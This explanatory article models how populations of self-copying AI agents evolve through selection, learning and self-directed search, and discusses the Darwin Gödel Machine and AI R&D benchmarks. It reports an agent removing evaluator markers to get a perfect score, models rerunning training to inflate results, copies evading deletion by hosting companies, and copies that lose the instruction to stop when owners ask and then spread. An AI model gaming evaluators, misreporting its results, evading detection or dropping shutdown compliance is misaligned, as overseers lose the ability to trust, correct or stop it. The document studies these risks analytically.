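In the model, every copy chooses between two actions in each generation, and only one of them works that time. Lo and Zhao keep the actions abstract, but renting machines is a concrete example. Suppose copies can rent from company A or company B, and in each generation one of the two finds and deletes every copy it hosts. Company A is safe in 60% of generations and company B in the other 40%, and no copy knows in advance which it will be. A lineage that always rented from A would die out the first time A deleted its copies. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its copies choose A, matching the odds that A is safe.

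Lo and Zhao call the cost of any other split growth regret. If a share f of the copies choose A, and p is the chance that A is safe, then

growth regret = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

With p at 0.6 and f at 0.4, regret is about 0.08, so the lineage typically ends each generation about 8% smaller than it could have been. Near the best split, regret rises with the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the regret.

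In the main example, the odds have just changed, raising the best value of f from 0.4 to 0.6. One copy in 10,000 already happens to use 0.6, and the rest still use 0.4.

### Selection, learning and search

Under Darwinian evolution, copies never change their habits, so the population adapts only as copies with the right habit outgrow the rest. Lo and Zhao prove that if some copies start with the right habit, regret eventually falls at a steady rate of 2Δ per generation, where Δ is the better lineage's advantage in logarithmic growth (0.081 in the example). The rarer the habit is at the start, the longer recovery takes, with no upper limit. In the example, making it ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. If no copy has it, the population never recovers, because the model leaves out mutation.

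In Lamarckian evolution, copies also pass on what they learn. In Lo and Zhao's model, the badly adapted lineage closes a fixed share, λ, of the gap between its habit and the best one in each generation. With this learning, the average recovery time has an upper limit however rare the right habit was, and the population recovers even if no copy had it. When λ is 10%, regret falls by about 19% per generation.

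Agent-directed evolution adds a search step before learning, in which the agent makes several variants of itself and an outside evaluator picks the best. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, up to a maximum set by the problem's difficulty (50% in the example). Search always speeds up recovery, and more variants speed it up further, but the benefit levels off if no single variant can close the whole gap.

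The table gives the average number of generations that the population needed in 200,000 simulated runs of the example.

| What the copies can do | Regret down to 10% | Regret down to 1% | Regret down to 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection alone | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Selection and learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Selection, learning and search, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Selection, learning and search, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

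This ranking depends on a condition. Learning beats selection in the long run only if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

which is 7.8% in the example. When λ was only 1%, the learning population needed 223 generations to cut its regret to 1%, against 145 for selection alone. Slow learning can be worse than none, because the learners become good enough to hold their own against the better lineage while still falling short of it. Search depends less on this condition. By Lo and Zhao's formula, one variant per generation would outpace selection in the example even if learning closed almost none of the gap.

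The model favors search by assuming that every variant moves in the right direction. Real agents often make themselves worse, as they did when they wrote skill packs without testing them. Suppose instead that only one variant in 20 helps, and that the agent makes ten per generation and keeps its old version if none is better. It would make no progress in 60% of generations. Even without learning, regret would still fall by about 23% per generation on average, compared with 15% for selection once the right habit is common. But the agent would have to run ten trials per generation, and its evaluator would have to distinguish small improvements from luck.

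Trials also use resources. If each variant adds 5% to the resources a generation needs, adapting in the original example takes the fewest resources with five variants per generation. On a problem where each variant can close at most half a percent of the gap, it takes the fewest with no variants.

### When the evaluator is wrong

Keeping the best of ten variants is a kind of selection, but the evaluator applies it before the agent leaves any successors. The outcome therefore depends on what the evaluator rewards. Lo and Zhao prove that an agent with a mistaken target approaches it exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one. Testing more variants gets the agent to the wrong target sooner, while its scores keep improving.

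Selection can still correct the mistake, since it depends on which copies survive, not on the scores. This requires some copies to already have the right habit, and it is slowest when the error is small. Suppose the best split is 60% but the evaluator aims for 55%. The agent would be close to 55% after about six generations. If one copy in 10,000 had the right habit, its descendants would need about 1,800 generations to become the majority. That is two and a half months if a generation lasts an hour and about five years if it lasts a day.

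In a real population, the correction might not happen at all. Lo and Zhao assume lineages so large that luck in what happens to single copies averages out, but a population of 1,000 would probably contain no copy with a habit that only one in 10,000 has. Selection also corrects behaviour only towards whatever spreads. If dishonest copies spread faster, selection would make the population more dishonest, even if people had told the evaluator to reward honesty.

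### From copying errors to planned redesign

The model treats selection, learning and search separately, but an agent that runs on a language model mixes them. Biologists call mutations random because a helpful mutation doesn't become more likely when an organism needs it. The changes a language model makes to an instruction file aren't random in this sense. It was trained on a lot of text about running servers, so it is much more likely than a program that changes letters at random to add a line about paying the server's rent, even if nobody chooses which files survive.

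Changes to copies therefore lie on a scale, from accidents to plans.

| How a change arises | Example | What shapes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying error | A model writes one wrong letter in its genome | Chance |
| Loose retelling | Notes condensed for a successor lose their qualifications | The model's writing habits |
| Edit for another reason | A code reviewer's persona file comes to describe a general assistant | The work the agent happens to do |
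| Untested fix | An agent writes itself a skill pack | The model's guess about what will help |
| Tested fix | An agent keeps a new tool only if its score rises | The guess and the test |
| Planned redesign | An agent designs its successor, including how that successor will make changes | A goal for the whole lineage |

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, set the threshold for self-evolution roughly in the middle of this scale. They count an agent as self-evolving only if it makes lasting changes to itself, in response to its own experience, "with the explicit objective of improving future performance". These changes range from "proto-evolution", such as adjusting a prompt after feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which an agent diagnoses its own faults and rebuilds itself without help. Fully autonomous self-evolution was still a goal when they wrote.

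The scale describes only where a change comes from. Human-directed or undirected selection can spread a change from any row of the table.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system that combines model-written changes with human-directed selection. Its name refers to an earlier theoretical machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

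The system began with one coding agent that had two simple tools and ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new agent on coding tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code. One run took about two weeks.

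On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included finer-grained editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. They also carried over to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one.

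People decided what counted as success. Both sets of tasks were public benchmarks that other people had built. The researchers set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change them. An agent's own code determined only how it wrote its successor.

Two comparison runs help separate selection from self-modification. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so the agents never became better at changing themselves. Scores improved early and then levelled off. In the other, each agent modified itself, but the system always built on the latest working version instead of choosing among parents, so one bad change made later progress harder. Both runs did worse than the full system, which kept an archive of past versions. In the lineage that led to its best agent, scores twice fell below the parent's and recovered, much as a harmful mutation in Avida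 turned out to be a necessary step. So selection among past versions helped even when a language model designed every change.

The Polyglot scores also illustrate how selecting on a noisy test can exaggerate improvement. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the system used to choose among agents but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of its apparent gain disappeared.

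A wrong target also did some damage. In a separate trial, the researchers asked the system to reduce the agent's false claims of having used a tool. According to Lo and Zhao, one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect such claims.

Later systems have moved further along the scale. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Live-SWE-Agent doesn't need generations, so it can improve in the time selection would take to eliminate the first few copies.

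### How good is deliberate improvement now?

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the code around a model. Improving the model itself is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement.

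Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would have this effect, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent that improved its successors this way would be selecting for lucky scores, and its successors wouldn't inherit the luck. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still fell short of it.

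*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) presents a broader test of 45 tasks from AI research, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap between the two, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. These figures understate how close the agents came to what was achievable, because the best score is often unattainable. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and took shortcuts.

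These percentages may not be good estimates of λ, the share of the gap that a lineage closes in each generation, because each comes from a single round that started from a baseline people chose. An agent that had already closed 30% of a gap would probably find the next 30% harder. Taken as λ, all the percentages except the one for pre-training would be far above the 7.8% that learning needed in Lo and Zhao's example. Some direct evidence also indicates that inherited learning is weak. A July test based on a complex board game suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

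People working with AI are doing much better than AI alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). It also found that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. In a small randomised trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

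*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that AI systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making further ones, but that no study has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The field is changing quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, released about a month earlier, scored 24.9% on RSI Bench.

The weakness of deliberate improvement in pre-training matters less than it seems for a population of copies, because the copies would mostly be changing their instructions, tools and running costs. A model from 2024 could already more than double an agent's score by changing its tools and workflow. Deliberate improvement is weakest in the weights, but selection also has few useful differences to act on there, because those differences have to come from training too.

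### Could agents stop evolution by copying themselves exactly?

An agent that can modify itself could also choose to make only exact copies, so that its descendants keep its goals. Selection would then have no variation to act on. Hintze asks whether a sufficiently capable model would prefer this or would accept imperfect copies for the chance to adapt. Deliberate self-modification would speed up evolution or stop it, depending on which the model chose.

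The argument assumes that the agent cares what its distant descendants want, and that it realises small edits could change this before such edits begin to alter its own goals. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to look that far ahead.

It also assumes that the agent can control everything its descendants inherit. A checksum can easily guarantee exact weights, but memories change in ordinary use, and an agent whose self-description had been restored kept acting on its old memories. To be safe, the agent would have to wipe or freeze those memories, which would lose what its copies had learned. If the agent rented its model, the company providing it could replace the model without asking.

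Finally, there must be no defectors. A population of 1,000 copies that lasts 100 generations makes about 100,000 copies. If a change slips through once in 1,000 copyings, about 100 altered lineages will appear. If one slips through once in a million, the chance of even one altered lineage is about 10%, so strict checks could work for a long time. Identical copies would also tend to reason alike, which makes the rule easier to keep. But an argument or malicious message that persuaded one copy to drop the rule would probably persuade many.

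Defectors would not necessarily win. Selection itself tends to favour accurate copying, as in Hintze's frozen populations, even when more variation would help in the long run. A frozen population does well while its surroundings stay the same, but once defenders learn to recognise it, every copy is vulnerable in the same way, and a lineage that had kept changing could replace it.

An agent could try to get both stability and progress by designing one update, testing it and sending it to every copy at once, as a company does with its software. The population would then improve without selection among its members. But the copies would need to stay in contact and trust whoever sent the updates, and defenders could attack the update channel.

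### What selection still adds

Selection is slower than deliberate self-improvement when an agent knows what it wants and can test for it. Selection matters more when no one can test a change in advance. For example, an agent can measure whether a new tool helps it solve more coding problems, but it can't easily measure whether a change will make hosting companies less likely to notice it next year. Selection can still act on that trait, because copies that are noticed less often are more likely to survive.

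Selection can also spread traits that no agent would choose. Suppose an agent shortens its instruction file to save money and, without wanting to escape its owner, cuts the line telling it to stop when its owner asks. If owners ask 5% of copies to stop in each generation, copies without the line will leave about 5% more successors and will grow from 1% of the population to 99% in about 180 generations. The reasons agents gave for their edits would mention only saving money.

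An agent could prevent this by checking each successor for missing instructions, as long as it thought to check and the check covered the right lines. Lo and Zhao's result about mistaken targets also applies, since an agent that tests only for cost will get cheaper successors whatever else they lose. Self-modification therefore doesn't replace selection. Agents that edit themselves often produce far more heritable differences than copying errors would, including untested side effects, and selection acts on all of them.
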